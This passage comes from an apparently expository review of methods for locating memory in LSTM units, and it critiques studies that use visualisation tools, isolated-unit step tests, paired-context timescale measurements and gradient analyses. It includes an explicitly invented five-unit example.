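Karpathy and colleagues were surprised to find diffuse gates in the first layer of all their models, and wrote that they struggled to explain them. A unit whose forget gate is below 0.9 most of the time keeps almost none of an old value after 100 characters. Any memory of that length was therefore probably in the higher layers, unless the first layer used feedback between units.

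### Tools for finding units

Looking through hundreds of coloured printouts is slow, so researchers soon built tools to help. In one of these, *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), the user marks a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The tool lists every unit whose value stays above the threshold throughout the phrase, and the user can also require that the units be off just before or after it. The tool then searches the whole dataset for other stretches of text where many of the same units are on, and shows the 50 best matches.

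In a language model trained on newspaper text, marking a noun phrase in Strobelt and colleagues' tool returned almost entirely noun phrases. The tool matches phrases using a set of units, so no single unit has to represent noun phrases. Strobelt and colleagues found that single readable units were rare in text and biological data, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. Such units were more common in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where some came on at the start of a standard chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. The researchers warn that the tool can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it.

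*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduces RNNVis, a tool that measures how each unit responds to each word. It averages the change in the unit's cell state from the step before the word to the word itself, over every occurrence in the data. Ming and colleagues call this average the expected response. The tool then groups related units and words. In a small language model, it put prepositions into one group and verbs such as "would" and "could" into another.

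The expected response covers a single step, combining what the unit writes at the word with what it discards, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts. A unit that reacts strongly to "she" and loses the value one word later gets the same score as a unit that keeps it to the end of the sentence. RNNVis also measures preserved information by comparing the size of a unit's value before and after each word, but a unit that erases one value and writes an equal one for a different reason would appear to have preserved everything.

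Ming and colleagues found that each word generally changed almost every unit, which suggests that writing to memory, at least, is widespread. The changes were still much sparser in an LSTM than in a plain recurrent network, and the researchers thought this might help explain the LSTM's longer memory. Two units in the small model both responded to "buy" and "sell", with opposite signs, so anyone who stopped searching after finding one would have missed the other.

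### Counting units

When a task requires counting, a unit's recorded activity can be compared with an exact count, not just an on or off state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained LSTMs of only ten units to recognise strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A single unit can do this by keeping its forget and input gates fully open, adding 1 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. The string is valid if the cell state is back at zero at the end.

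Weiss and her co-authors plotted the cell states of all ten units, and the counting was clearly visible as a steady climb followed by a steady descent. For strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, two units counted. A counter's raw trace never settles, but its difference trace would be a sustained step, since one extra a at the start raises every later value by 1.

The first network trained on strings with up to 100 a's and worked up to 256. Beyond that, it began to reject correct strings and accept those with one b too many. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to gates that don't open fully, so that a unit might add 0.99 for each a but subtract only 0.98 for each b. After 100 a's and 100 b's, such a unit is at 1 instead of 0, and one more b brings it almost to 0. Because the unit's flaw explains the network's particular mistake, it is better evidence that the network uses the unit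 than a matching pattern alone.

The comparison network used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM whose state stays between −1 and 1. It correctly distinguished equal from unequal numbers of a's and b's up to about 38, although its plots showed no clear counter. A network can evidently hold a count that can't be read from its individual units.

### Near-whole numbers in ordinary text

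These strings are artificial, and a ten-unit network has little room for anything but counters. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, looked for the same behaviour in larger networks trained on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Even with raw text, the forget gates were mostly close to 0 or 1, and the amount each unit wrote (input gate times candidate value) was mostly close to −1, 0 or 1. A unit that keeps its whole previous value and adds only integers will hold an integer, and the recorded cell states did cluster around integers.

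The quantity that units tracked depended on the text. In one version, Shibata and his co-authors added plain brackets around every phrase, and one unit out of 1,000 tracked nesting depth with a correlation of 0.998. The same unit's hidden state was scattered, so recording $h$ would have largely missed the nesting depth.

When the brackets also carried labels, such as "noun phrase" or "verb phrase", no single unit purely encoded the depth of one phrase type. A small classifier (a probe) could tell whether a word was inside a verb phrase with 99.1 per cent accuracy from 51 of the 1,000 units, and with 87 per cent accuracy from 12. Guessing gives about 70 per cent. On raw text without brackets, the cell states still followed the phrase structure, but less accurately. The one-unit counter appeared when the input explicitly marked every opening and closing, as quotation marks and the braces in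 C code do. The results of Shibata and colleagues give little reason to expect such a unit for facts that a network has to infer.

### From "on inside quotes" to "stores the quote"

A unit that is on inside quotation marks and off outside them may be storing the fact that a quote is open, but the same pattern could have other causes.

Examples of single units can mislead because they are selected from many. The best *War and Peace* network had several hundred units, and a published passage shows one of them over a few hundred characters. With so many units, some will match a short passage by chance. A unit that follows quotes through a whole book is unlikely to do so by chance, but Karpathy and colleagues didn't report how often the quote unit was on when it should have been off.

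A unit can also respond to a recurring cue. Dialogue in a novel is full of "I", "you" and question marks, which are rarer in narration. A unit that reacts to these, and whose response fades within 20 steps, would stay on through most of a long conversation without any record of the opening quotation mark. Comments in C have similar cues because they contain English words instead of code. The line-length unit is harder to explain this way, because the letters in the middle of a line don't show how far back the last line break was.

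A unit's memory of past input is easily confused with its response to the current input, as an example from brain research shows. In *Investigating the temporal dynamics of electroencephalogram (EEG) microstates using recurrent neural networks*, Sikka, Jamalabadi and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs on electrical activity recorded at the scalp. They reduced the recordings to a sequence of four recurring patterns, labelled A to D, each lasting roughly 80 milliseconds. The network had to compress a stretch of this sequence and then reproduce it. Many units were too complex to interpret, but one was on whenever the label was A, and another seemed to track changes between the pairs A/B and C/D.

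The network received the current label as input every 4 milliseconds, so a unit could track A without memory. The evidence for the other unit is no stronger, because Sikka and colleagues scored each transition by the difference between a unit's values in the two states. A unit that was high during C and D and low during A and B would get large scores for those transitions, even if it had no information about the previous state. The network as a whole needed memory to reproduce the sequence, but these recordings don't show where that memory was stored.

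Even a unit whose activation depends on the opening quotation mark may only be copying a memory stored in another unit. For example, unit X might store the fact that a quotation is open, with a forget gate of 0.999, while unit Y has a forget gate of 0.1, an input gate of 0.9 and a candidate value computed from X's hidden state. While X is on and its output gate is open, Y's candidate is 0.95 and its cell state settles at 0.95. In a coloured printout the two units look the same, except that Y lags by one character. If X cleared, Y would fall to 0.095 at the next step. Stacked layers make copying easier, because each layer receives the hidden states of the layer below as its input.

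Recording the gates together with the cell state can settle part of this. In the expansion that Levy and colleagues used, the share of the opening quotation mark's candidate value that remains in a unit is the input gate at that step multiplied by every forget gate since. This share is still large for X after 200 characters, but for Y it is less than one in a billion after ten, so Y must be receiving the information repeatedly. A large share shows that a unit has kept what it wrote at the quotation mark, but not that the rest of the network uses it. To test for use, later studies of the "sentiment neuron" and of units for grammatical number also changed or removed the units.

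### What a count over all units adds

A systematic count applies the same test to every unit and includes the units that fail. For quotes, the natural scores are the hit rate (how often the unit is on inside quotes) and the false-alarm rate (how often it is on outside them). Even a low false-alarm rate matters when little of the text is in quotes. If a tenth of a text is in quotes, and a unit has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, nearly a third of the characters where it is on are outside quotes.

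Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed how much the choice of score matters by testing units in image-recognition networks that other researchers had described as detectors for particular objects. Even the most selective units were poor detectors when measured by hit and false-alarm rates. One common method hides this because it uses only the images that activate a unit most strongly, which leaves out the objects that the unit misses. Those networks were not LSTMs, but judging an LSTM unit by its response to a hand-picked passage has the same weakness.

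Counting units also shows whether an easily interpreted one is typical. *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks* (2020) scored LSTM units on a maze task that requires memory, measuring their selectivity for the direction of the turn and for the phase of the task. Significantly more units were strongly selective for phase than for turn direction, so presenting only one striking turn unit would have given the wrong impression of the layer.

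Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, trained networks to watch noisy moving dots and report whether they were drifting left or right. To separate memory from a reaction to the current input, they tested whether each unit's activity built up faster when the motion was clearer. About 73 per cent of the LSTM units met this criterion. Because the test requires only a statistically significant relationship, it counts units that carry a faint trace or a copy of the accumulated evidence along with the units that do the accumulating. The percentage may therefore overstate how distributed the code is.

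Far more units can carry a fact than the network needs. The most selective units are also not necessarily the important ones. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews experiments in which removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing units with no clear preference.

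## Feeding test signals to units taken out of the network

What a researcher learns from recording a network on ordinary text depends on what the text contains. Engineers studying an unfamiliar circuit usually apply a standard signal and measure the output. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) did this to LSTM units one at a time. They wanted a method that works for any kind of sequence, because finding a unit that responds to quotes requires a person who can recognise quotes, and a series of stock prices has no features that are so easy to recognise.

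### One unit on its own

The procedure starts from a trained network. The researchers pick one unit, keep its weights and drop all the other units. With a single input channel, the matrices in the LSTM equations then shrink to single numbers. The forget gate, for example, becomes

$$f_t = \sigma(u_f x_t + w_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is now only the unit's own previous hidden state. This one-unit system receives a step input, which is 0 for the first half of the run and 1 for the second half, and in a separate run a sine wave. The researchers match both inputs to the range and main frequencies of the training data, record the unit's output $h$, and calculate five measures.

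| Measure | Input | Definition | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output change | Step | Final output minus initial output | Strength and direction of the response |
| Settling time | Step | Steps from the change in input until the output is close to its final value | Whether the unit is fast or slow |
| Amplitude | Sine | Difference between the highest and lowest output | Contribution to the network's output |
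| Frequency | Sine | Frequency at which the output has most power | Whether the unit keeps the input's rhythm |
| Correlation | Sine | $\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)(h_t - \bar h)$ | Whether the output rises and falls with the input |

For settling time, a response counts as settled once it is inside a "90% threshold window", presumably within 10 per cent of its final value. The correlation is an unnormalised sum, so it can exceed 1 and grows with the amplitude and length of the test.

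All five published measures describe only the hidden state. The researchers' released code, *Response charactrization for interpretation of the dynamics of long short term memory*, includes a script that also plots the internal state and the gates.

### Four datasets

Hasani, Amini and colleagues trained networks of 128 units on four problems. One network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, reading each image as a sequence of 784 pixels. The second forecast the S&P 500 stock index, and the third forecast carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The fourth used a protein's amino acid sequence to predict how parts of the protein fold. The table gives the mean over all units and, after the ±, the spread.

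| Measure | Sequential MNIST | S&P 500 | Carbon dioxide | Protein folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling time (steps) | 6.96 ± 4.08 | 5.62 ± 1.73 | 5.65 ± 1.64 | 7.96 ± 6.65 |
| Output change | −0.04 ± 0.58 | 0.02 ± 0.16 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.08 ± 0.54 |
| Amplitude | 0.73 ± 0.30 | 0.31 ± 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.22 |
| Correlation | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 2.07 ± 1.21 |
| Frequency | 9.83 ± 0.46 | 2.86 ± 2.19 | 9.83 ± 0.08 | 10.36 ± 1.65 |

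The mean output change was near zero because about half of the units raised their output when the input came on and the rest lowered it.

The settling times are short. On MNIST, the 128 units' settling times have a standard deviation of 4.08, so none can be more than 46 steps above the mean, and even the slowest unit settled within 53 steps. (The original caption labels 4.08 a variance, which would make the limit lower still.) For a smaller MNIST network of 64 units, the plot of settling times in Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), extends only to about 20 steps.

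The paper's text describes the protein network's units as the fastest to settle of the four networks, but its table gives them the longest mean settling time. Hasani's thesis repeats both claims. They could both be true if most of the protein units settled very quickly and a few were slow enough to raise the mean, which the wide spread allows. The discrepancy may also be a mistake.

The researchers checked settling time once inside a running network. They fed the 64-unit network an image of a 6 and sorted the units' activity by the settling times they had measured in isolation. Units with short settling times reacted almost at once, and those with long ones reacted slightly later. Settling time therefore seems to predict how quickly a unit reacts in the network, though the evidence is one image judged by eye. This check doesn't establish that settling time also predicts how long a unit holds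 a value.

### Did the measures find the units that matter?

The researchers also switched off units one at a time in each 128-unit network and plotted the resulting error against the unit's output change and amplitude. On the MNIST and carbon dioxide data, switching off units with large responses raised the error more. In the stock network, switching off units at the extremes of the ranking raised the error more than switching off those in the middle. In the protein network, the error stayed about the same whichever unit they switched off.

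Hasani, Amini and colleagues also count the protein result as a success, because they had judged from the measures that the protein network's units contributed equally. That judgment is hard to accept because, in the table, output change varied almost as much between protein units (0.54) as between MNIST units (0.58), where removal did show a trend. The carbon dioxide units were the most alike, yet the large ones still mattered more. The measures helped to rank units within some networks, but did not indicate that the ranking would fail in the protein network.

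Even where the ranking worked, it isn't evidence about memory, because a unit with a large output usually contributes more to the output layer's weighted sum whether it is storing an old event or reacting to the current pixel. The researchers did not plot the damage against settling time, the only one of the five measures that concerns duration.

### What changes in a larger network

To see the effect of network size, the researchers retrained networks of 32 to 320 units from scratch on each dataset. Mean amplitude fell roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of units. They conclude that each unit needs to contribute less in a larger network.

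A mean that falls as $1/N$ would also fit a sparse code. If ten units respond strongly whatever the size of the network and the others stay silent, the same total is divided among more units as the network grows. The spread distinguishes the two cases. With ten equally responsive units out of 128 and the rest silent, the standard deviation would be 3.4 times the mean, but the reported spread is less than half the mean in all four networks. Most units evidently respond to a sine wave, though they may still differ greatly in what they store.

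Settling time barely changed with network size, except in the protein network, where it fell quickly. The researchers found that this network was overfitting (memorising its training examples) as it grew. They suggest that the other three networks learn the time delays present in the data, however many units they have.

The settling times may instead reflect the forget gates' starting values. If the forget gate is constant and the output stays small, a unit comes within 10 per cent of its final value after about 2.3 time constants. With a forget-gate bias of 1, a common starting value, this takes about 7 steps. That is close to all four means in the table, so training may have changed most forget gates very little. The paper does not report measurements of the same networks before training, which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

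### The observability argument

Hasani, Amini and colleagues present their tests as a substitute for a mathematical analysis they considered too difficult. In control theory, a system is observable if, for any two different starting states, some input sequence leads to different outputs. They treat observability as a precondition for interpreting a system analytically. Work from the 1990s provides a usable criterion for plain recurrent networks. The matrix of recurrent weights must be invertible and every hidden unit must affect the output, with some restrictions on the input weights. Hasani and colleagues argue that the forget gate in an LSTM adds a term with no upper bound, which narrows the range of observable behaviour in a way that is hard to write down.

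The question is easier if the hidden state counts as the output, as it does in the single-unit tests. If two states have different hidden states, their outputs already differ. If only their cell states differ, the same input gives both runs the same gates and candidate values at the next step. The new cell states still differ because a sigmoid forget gate never reaches exactly 0. The new hidden states differ too, because the output gate never reaches 0 and $\tanh$ gives different results for different inputs. In exact arithmetic, every LSTM layer is therefore observable in this sense.

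This property is too weak to help locate memory. A difference of $10^{-10}$ counts as much as a difference of 1, and the definition allows any input sequence, including ones the network will never receive.

### A lasting output to a lasting input

A unit needs no memory to respond to a step input for as long as it lasts, because the input stays on. For example, a unit whose forget gate is 0 and whose input gate is 1 replaces its stored value with its candidate value at every step. When the input switches on, the unit's output jumps and stays up, so its output change is large. The output returns to its old level at the next step after the input switches off.

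Settling time doesn't separate good memory units from bad ones either, because $\tanh$ squashes the output. The table compares two invented units with constant gates, an open output gate and no feedback.

| | Leaky unit | Near-perfect integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 0.7 | 0.999 |
| Amount written at each step while the input is on | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Settling time of $h$ after a step input | 7 steps | 7 steps |
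| Share of a single write left after 20 silent steps | 0.08% | 98% |
| Share left after 200 silent steps | 0 | 82% |

The leaky unit settles because it soon loses as much as it gains. The integrator's cell state is still climbing towards 220 after seven steps, but it has reached 1.5, where $\tanh$ is already above 0.9, so the hidden state can rise little further. A mean settling time of 7 could therefore come from units that forget within ten steps or from units that remember for hundreds.

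The input also acts on the gates. Suppose a unit's forget gate has a bias of 5 and a weight of −4 on the input. With the input at 0, the gate is at 0.993 and the time constant is 149 steps. With the input at 1, the gate drops to 0.73 and the time constant to 3 steps. A step test holds the input at 1 and so measures the shorter time constant, but the unit's memory across a gap with no input depends on the longer one.

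The last two rows of the table describe the test that would measure memory, in which a brief input is followed by silence. A researcher would run the unit on silence until it is steady, switch the input on for one step, and then return to silence. Subtracting a second run without the pulse gives the difference trace for both $c$ and $h$. Mahto and colleagues assume this input when deriving their time constant. On MNIST, a black pixel naturally serves as silence. Stock prices have no obvious equivalent, so it would be better to compare two ordinary sequences that differ at a single step.

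### What isolation takes away

A pulse test on an isolated unit would still leave out the effects of the rest of the layer. In a layer of 128 units, each unit has 512 recurrent weights, one from every unit's hidden state to each of its three gates and its candidate value. Only four of these come from the unit itself, so isolation removes the other 508. Suppose a unit's forget gate has a bias of 0, and other units add 7 to the input to its sigmoid while there is something to remember. The gate is then at 0.999 in the network but at 0.5 in isolation. Isolation also breaks every feedback loop that involves more than one unit.

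The MNIST results suggest that something of this kind happened. The digits have a blank margin, so roughly the last hundred pixels are usually black, and a network that classifies them correctly must retain information about the digit through that stretch. If a settling time of 20 steps accurately reflected memory, the time constant would be about 9 steps, and a unit would retain only about a hundred-thousandth of a stored value after a hundred steps. Either the squashed output concealed units with long memories, or the network relied on gate control and feedback that disappeared when the researchers took the units out, and the data don't show which.

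Abulikemu, Suckling and Mamalakis (2026), in *Intrinsic timescale placement shapes temporal computation and learning in recurrent networks*, more recently measured how far a unit's behaviour in a network can depart from its own time constant. They used leaky units, which have a fixed decay rate and no gates. In one set of networks, every unit had the same time constant, so tests on isolated units would have found no differences between them. The researchers fed in random noise and estimated each unit's effective timescale from how long its activity stayed correlated with itself. The standard deviation of the log timescales was 0.05 without recurrent connections, 0.30 with fixed random connections and 1.08 with trained ones. At 1.08, a unit one standard deviation above the average is about three times as slow as the average unit.

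Abulikemu and colleagues also kept the connections and the set of time constants fixed but reassigned the time constants among the units. This changed the effective timescales and, on memory tasks, the error. They cite 2024 work by Khajehabdollahi and colleagues in which the training regime determined whether long timescales came from single units or from the network. Gated units should depend on their neighbours at least as much as these units do, because in an LSTM the neighbours help set the decay rate.

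### Tests on whole networks

Later studies mostly still used controlled inputs but left the network intact. *Inferring the dynamics of oscillatory systems using recurrent neural networks* (2019) trained LSTMs and simpler gated networks to imitate oscillators, then disturbed the trained networks to measure their response curves. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) used linear systems to approximate whole trained networks, including LSTMs, near states where their activity stops changing. In networks trained to produce a sine wave, the approximation had one oscillating mode, whose frequency matched the requested one. Both studies describe the behaviour of the network and don't attribute it to individual units.

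*Short note on the behavior of recurrent neural network* (Yeo, 2019) comes closest to the missing pulse test. Yeo trained seven LSTMs of 128 units to predict the next value of a chaotic series in which each value depends partly on the one 17 steps earlier. The networks differed in how much noise their training data contained. Yeo then added 1 to a single input, supplied the correct series for the next 149 steps, and tracked the prediction error. In a network trained with little noise, the pulse caused a large error that disappeared after about 20 steps. With the noisiest training data, the error was smaller but lasted 25 to 30 steps.

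Yeo attributes the longer effect to feedback, because networks trained on noisy data gave more weight to their own hidden state and less to the input. This supports the case against isolating units. But the 20 to 30 steps are not an upper limit on memory, because the pulse was an error that was best forgotten, and the correct values that followed helped the network recover.

A pulse that the network has to remember makes a better test. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) uses such tasks with several kinds of network, including LSTMs of 20 to 50 units. In one task, the network receives two pulses of different strengths, separated by up to 24 steps, and must report which was stronger 15 steps after the second. A correct answer shows that the network's state carried the strength of the first pulse across the gap, but doesn't show which units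 carried it.

Small disturbances during the gap can also indicate how a network holds a value. A self-reinforcing loop with two stable values should cancel a small disturbance, whereas a near-perfect integrator should keep it along with the stored value. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) disturbed the states of trained networks to see whether they recovered, and also ran the networks on strings several orders of magnitude longer than the training strings.

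Some networks hold information without any steady value. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) draws on more than 35,000 trained recurrent networks and identifies two ways of bridging a delay. In one, the network's state passes through a region where it changes very slowly. In the other, a limit cycle, the state moves around a closed loop, so the units' activity keeps changing while the memory lasts. A difference trace from a unit in such a network could rise and fall throughout the delay, matching neither an impulse response nor a sustained step.

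## Changing an early input and timing how long each unit differs

A researcher can measure difference traces without removing any units or connections from the network. They first turn off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so that the two runs differ only because of the event.

### The procedure

Suppose a network reads X or Y and, 200 steps later, has to report which one it read. The researcher writes many pairs of sequences that differ only in whether they start with X or Y. For subject–verb agreement, a pair could begin "the letter from the lawyer" and "the letters from the lawyer". The researcher records $c$ and $h$ for every unit at every step and subtracts the values in one run from those in the other.

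The raw differences are hard to compare because units have different ranges. A difference of 0.5 is trivial in a unit that counts from 0 to 40, but large in one that stays between −0.3 and 0.3. The researcher therefore divides each unit's difference by that unit's standard deviation over all steps of many unrelated sequences. If X and Y are equally common, a unit that does nothing but store this fact throughout has a scaled difference of 2. When a unit hardly varies, dividing by its tiny standard deviation can make a negligible difference look large, so the raw difference is worth keeping too.

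The difference within a single pair also depends on the rest of its sequences, so the researcher averages over many pairs. If they always subtract the Y run from the X run, the average keeps only the part of the response with a consistent sign. A unit that rises for X in half of the pairs and falls in the other half averages to zero. Averaging absolute differences would detect that unit, but would also give high scores to the irregular differences of a chaotic network.

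Averaging can also change the shape of a trace. Suppose a unit holds a value unchanged but has a 10 per cent chance of clearing it at each new word. Each individual trace stays flat and then ends suddenly. The average falls smoothly, dropping below half after seven words, exactly as the trace of a leaky unit with a forget gate of 0.9 does, so the two kinds of unit can be told apart only from their individual traces.

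The last step is to set thresholds. Control pairs that differ in something the network doesn't need to remember, such as one filler symbol, help show how large a difference must be to matter. Choosing the thresholds on one set of pairs and counting units on another guards against chance matches.

### A constructed example with five units

The numbers in this example are invented. A network has to report after 200 steps whether the first symbol was X or Y. At step 185 it receives a cue, the same in both runs, that the answer is due. The researcher averages 400 pairs. If single pairs scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.2 is four standard errors from zero. They sort units by the size of the scaled difference in $c$:

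- **No response:** below 0.2 at every step.
- **Impulse response:** above 0.2 at the event, and below 0.2 from step 10 onwards.
- **Sustained step response:** above 0.2 at the event, and at least half of that first value at every step up to 200.

| Unit | Forget gate | At the event | Step 5 | Step 20 | Step 100 | Step 190 | Step 200 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.80 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Impulse |
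| 2 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | No response |
| 3 | 0.999 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.23 | Sustained step |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.60 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 | None |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 | 1.39 | None |

Unit 4 decays too slowly to count as an impulse and too fast to count as a sustained step. It drops below half of its first value at step 35 and below 0.2 only at step 103. With a delay of 30 steps, it would count as a sustained step.

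Unit 5 doesn't respond at the event but jumps after the cue, because unit 3's output gate opens then and unit 5 copies the fact from it. A recording that stopped at step 180 would have shown no response in unit 5. Unit 3's hidden state would also show little change until the cue and then jump, because its output gate stays almost closed until then.

A network could even bridge the whole delay with late, brief responses. Russell, Benetos and d'Avila Garcez tested small networks on recalling the input from a fixed number of steps earlier in *On the Memory Properties of Recurrent Neural Models* (2017). They point out that a plain recurrent network could in theory solve this task by passing each input along a chain of blocks of units, one block per step, with the output layer reading the last block. Each unit would then differ for only one step, at a delay set by its block's place in the chain.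 The first block would show impulse responses and the other blocks would fit none of the classes. No unit would show a sustained step, although the layer as a whole would hold the information throughout the delay.

### Earlier paired tests

No study seems to have sorted LSTM units into exactly these three classes, so there are no published counts for them. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* has a similar aim but ranks isolated units on continuous scales.

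In an early paired test, Hermans and Schrauwen (*Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2013) trained networks with five layers of about 700 plain recurrent units to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. They ran each network on two copies of a passage, one with a single random typo after 100 characters, and measured the distance between the two hidden states as the text went on, averaging over 50,000 cases.

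In a network where every layer fed the output, the typo's effect faded quickly in the three lower layers and lasted longer in the two upper ones. When only the top layer fed the output, the effect lasted a very long time in the upper three layers. The layers of an untrained network differed far less from one another, so training had produced most of the contrast. However, the distance between two states of a layer doesn't show whether the difference was in one unit or 700, and remembering a typo is of little use to a network.

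Researchers still use related methods on newer networks. *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems* compares responses to the same sounds in different contexts. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) shuffles the earlier input to a non-LSTM network and finds temporal receptive windows that grow from about one symbol in the first layer to about a hundred in the fourth.

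### The same words after different contexts

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured the timescales of individual LSTM units with a method adapted from brain research. They mainly studied a word-level language model by Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units. They gave it 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each made of two parts joined by a comma and "and". For comparison, they kept the second part, which was always more than 25 words long, and replaced the first with passages from elsewhere in the novel, 30 in all. They then averaged the absolute difference in each unit between the original and comparison runs at every word of the shared part.

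Because this design changes a whole clause instead of one event, researchers can use it to find a unit that carries any information from the earlier text without first guessing what that information is. The design doesn't identify what the unit carries.

The difference lasted longer in the second layer as a whole than in the first. Chien and her co-authors then fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each second-layer unit's difference and defined the unit's timescale as the time the curve took to fall by half. They repeated the analysis on the top layer of a character-level model.

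| | Word-level model | Character-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Units with a timescale | 635 of 650 | 1,012 of 1,024 |
| Short timescales | About 70% under 3 words | Over 63% under 3 characters |
| Long timescales | About 13% over 7 words | Under 15% over 10 characters |

Most units therefore resemble the impulse response, but a minority hold a difference for longer. That minority is 13 per cent of the 635 units, or about 80, which is far more than one or two dedicated memory cells. Some of them still differed strongly after more than 20 words, but the test's 25-word window is too short to show whether any difference would last for 200.

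The way Chien and colleagues chose and timed units also limits a comparison with the three classes. They left out 15 word-level units. One did not fit the curve, and the other 14 showed either no difference before the shared words began or a difference that grew after they began. Such units resemble units 2 and 5 in the constructed example, so the published distribution leaves out clear cases of no response and of late response.

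The definition of the timescale is least reliable for the units that forget least. If $Y(0)$ is the difference at the first shared word and $Y(24)$ the difference at the last word of the window, the curve is halfway down at $(Y(0)+Y(24))/2$, but the printed formula uses $(Y(0)-Y(24))/2$. These are equal only if the difference has vanished by the last word. For a unit that falls from 1.0 to 0.6, the halfway point is 0.8, but the printed formula gives 0.2, which the unit doesn't reach within the window. The paper also describes the recorded values as cell states in one place and as hidden units in others, and these can differ.

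*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) had already identified the roles of three units in this model. The "syntax unit" had a timescale of about 7 words and ranked 64th of 635. The two units for singular and plural number had timescales of only about 3 words, even though they track number over long distances. A likely reason is that the words after "and" often bring a new subject, whose number overwrites the old one in both runs. The timescale measures how long a unit kept old context in these sentences, and the unit may be able to keep a fact for much longer.

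The ranking of units by timescale was fairly stable. Timescales from *Anna Karenina* correlated at 0.82 with those from 500 Wikipedia sentences, and splitting sentences at the 15th word instead of at the conjunction gave a correlation of 0.83. Most units had a similar timescale when the words of the earlier clause were shuffled instead of replaced, which suggests that they respond more to which words occurred than to their order. A few units, nearly all with long timescales, differed for longer when the replacement was a coherent passage.

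When Chien and colleagues instead used pairs of consecutive sentences, separated by a full stop, most units had a timescale near zero, as if the network cleared its memory at the end of each sentence. Hermans and Schrauwen had seen similar behaviour in their plain networks, which could keep an opening bracket in memory for almost 300 characters but stopped predicting the closing one after a full stop. The training data may explain this behaviour in the word-level LSTM. Its Wikipedia test set consists of unrelated sentences, and if the training set does too, remembering the previous sentence would not have helped the network during training.

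### Controllers and integrators

Chien and colleagues then asked whether units with long timescales are also connected differently from other units. They looked at the weights from each unit's hidden state to the input and forget gates of the other units in the layer, since these weights let one unit influence what another writes or keeps. Units with longer timescales tended to have more very strong outgoing weights (a correlation of 0.31), and the syntax unit had the most.

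They next kept only the 258 largest weights and searched for the most tightly connected group, in which every unit has at least five of these links to other members. The group contained many units with medium and long timescales, and they called its members "controllers". They also drew a map that placed units with similar outgoing weights close together. The controllers lay around its edge, while some of the units with the longest timescales lay near the centre, which means that their outgoing weights were close to the average pattern. They called these central units "integrators" because of their map position and timescales, without having tested whether the units add up their inputs like a mathematical integrator.

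To test whether the groups matter, Chien and colleagues switched off 9 controllers or 10 integrators and measured how far the model's probability for the correct next word fell. For comparison, they switched off the same number of random units from the same layer, using 100 batches of 1,000 words. The table gives Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread across batches. A negative value means that switching off the group hurt prediction more than switching off random units.

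| Units switched off | All words | Last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 controllers | −4.85 | 0.67 |
| 10 integrators | 2.50 | −0.34 |

Overall, removing the controllers did far more damage than removing random units, while removing the integrators did less. At sentence ends, the order reversed. Chien and colleagues had expected integrators to matter most there because more context is available by then.

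The result for controllers is strong but provides little evidence about memory. Controllers were selected for their large weights into other units' gates, so removing them should disturb the layer whether or not they store anything. The result for integrators at sentence ends is closer to a test of memory, but it is weak. Its $p$-value is 0.017, and the usual correction for four comparisons would require 0.0125. The small effect also means some of the units with the longest timescales were among the least important for ordinary prediction.

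The wiring pattern did not carry over well to other networks. A smaller LSTM, with 100 units per layer, and a GRU model both had a similar minority of long-timescale units, but those units did not have more strong connections in either model. The small LSTM had integrators near the centre of its map, while the GRU and the character-level LSTM did not. Chien and colleagues describe the wiring analysis as exploratory. Training on text seems to commonly produce a small group of slow units, but the division into controllers and integrators may be particular to one model.

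### Using gradients instead of pairs

A gradient gives the effect of a very small change to an early input without the need for a second sequence. In 2020, Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq, in *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, applied this to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. For a delay of $\tau$ words they computed

$$G_\tau = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial e_{t-\tau}}$$

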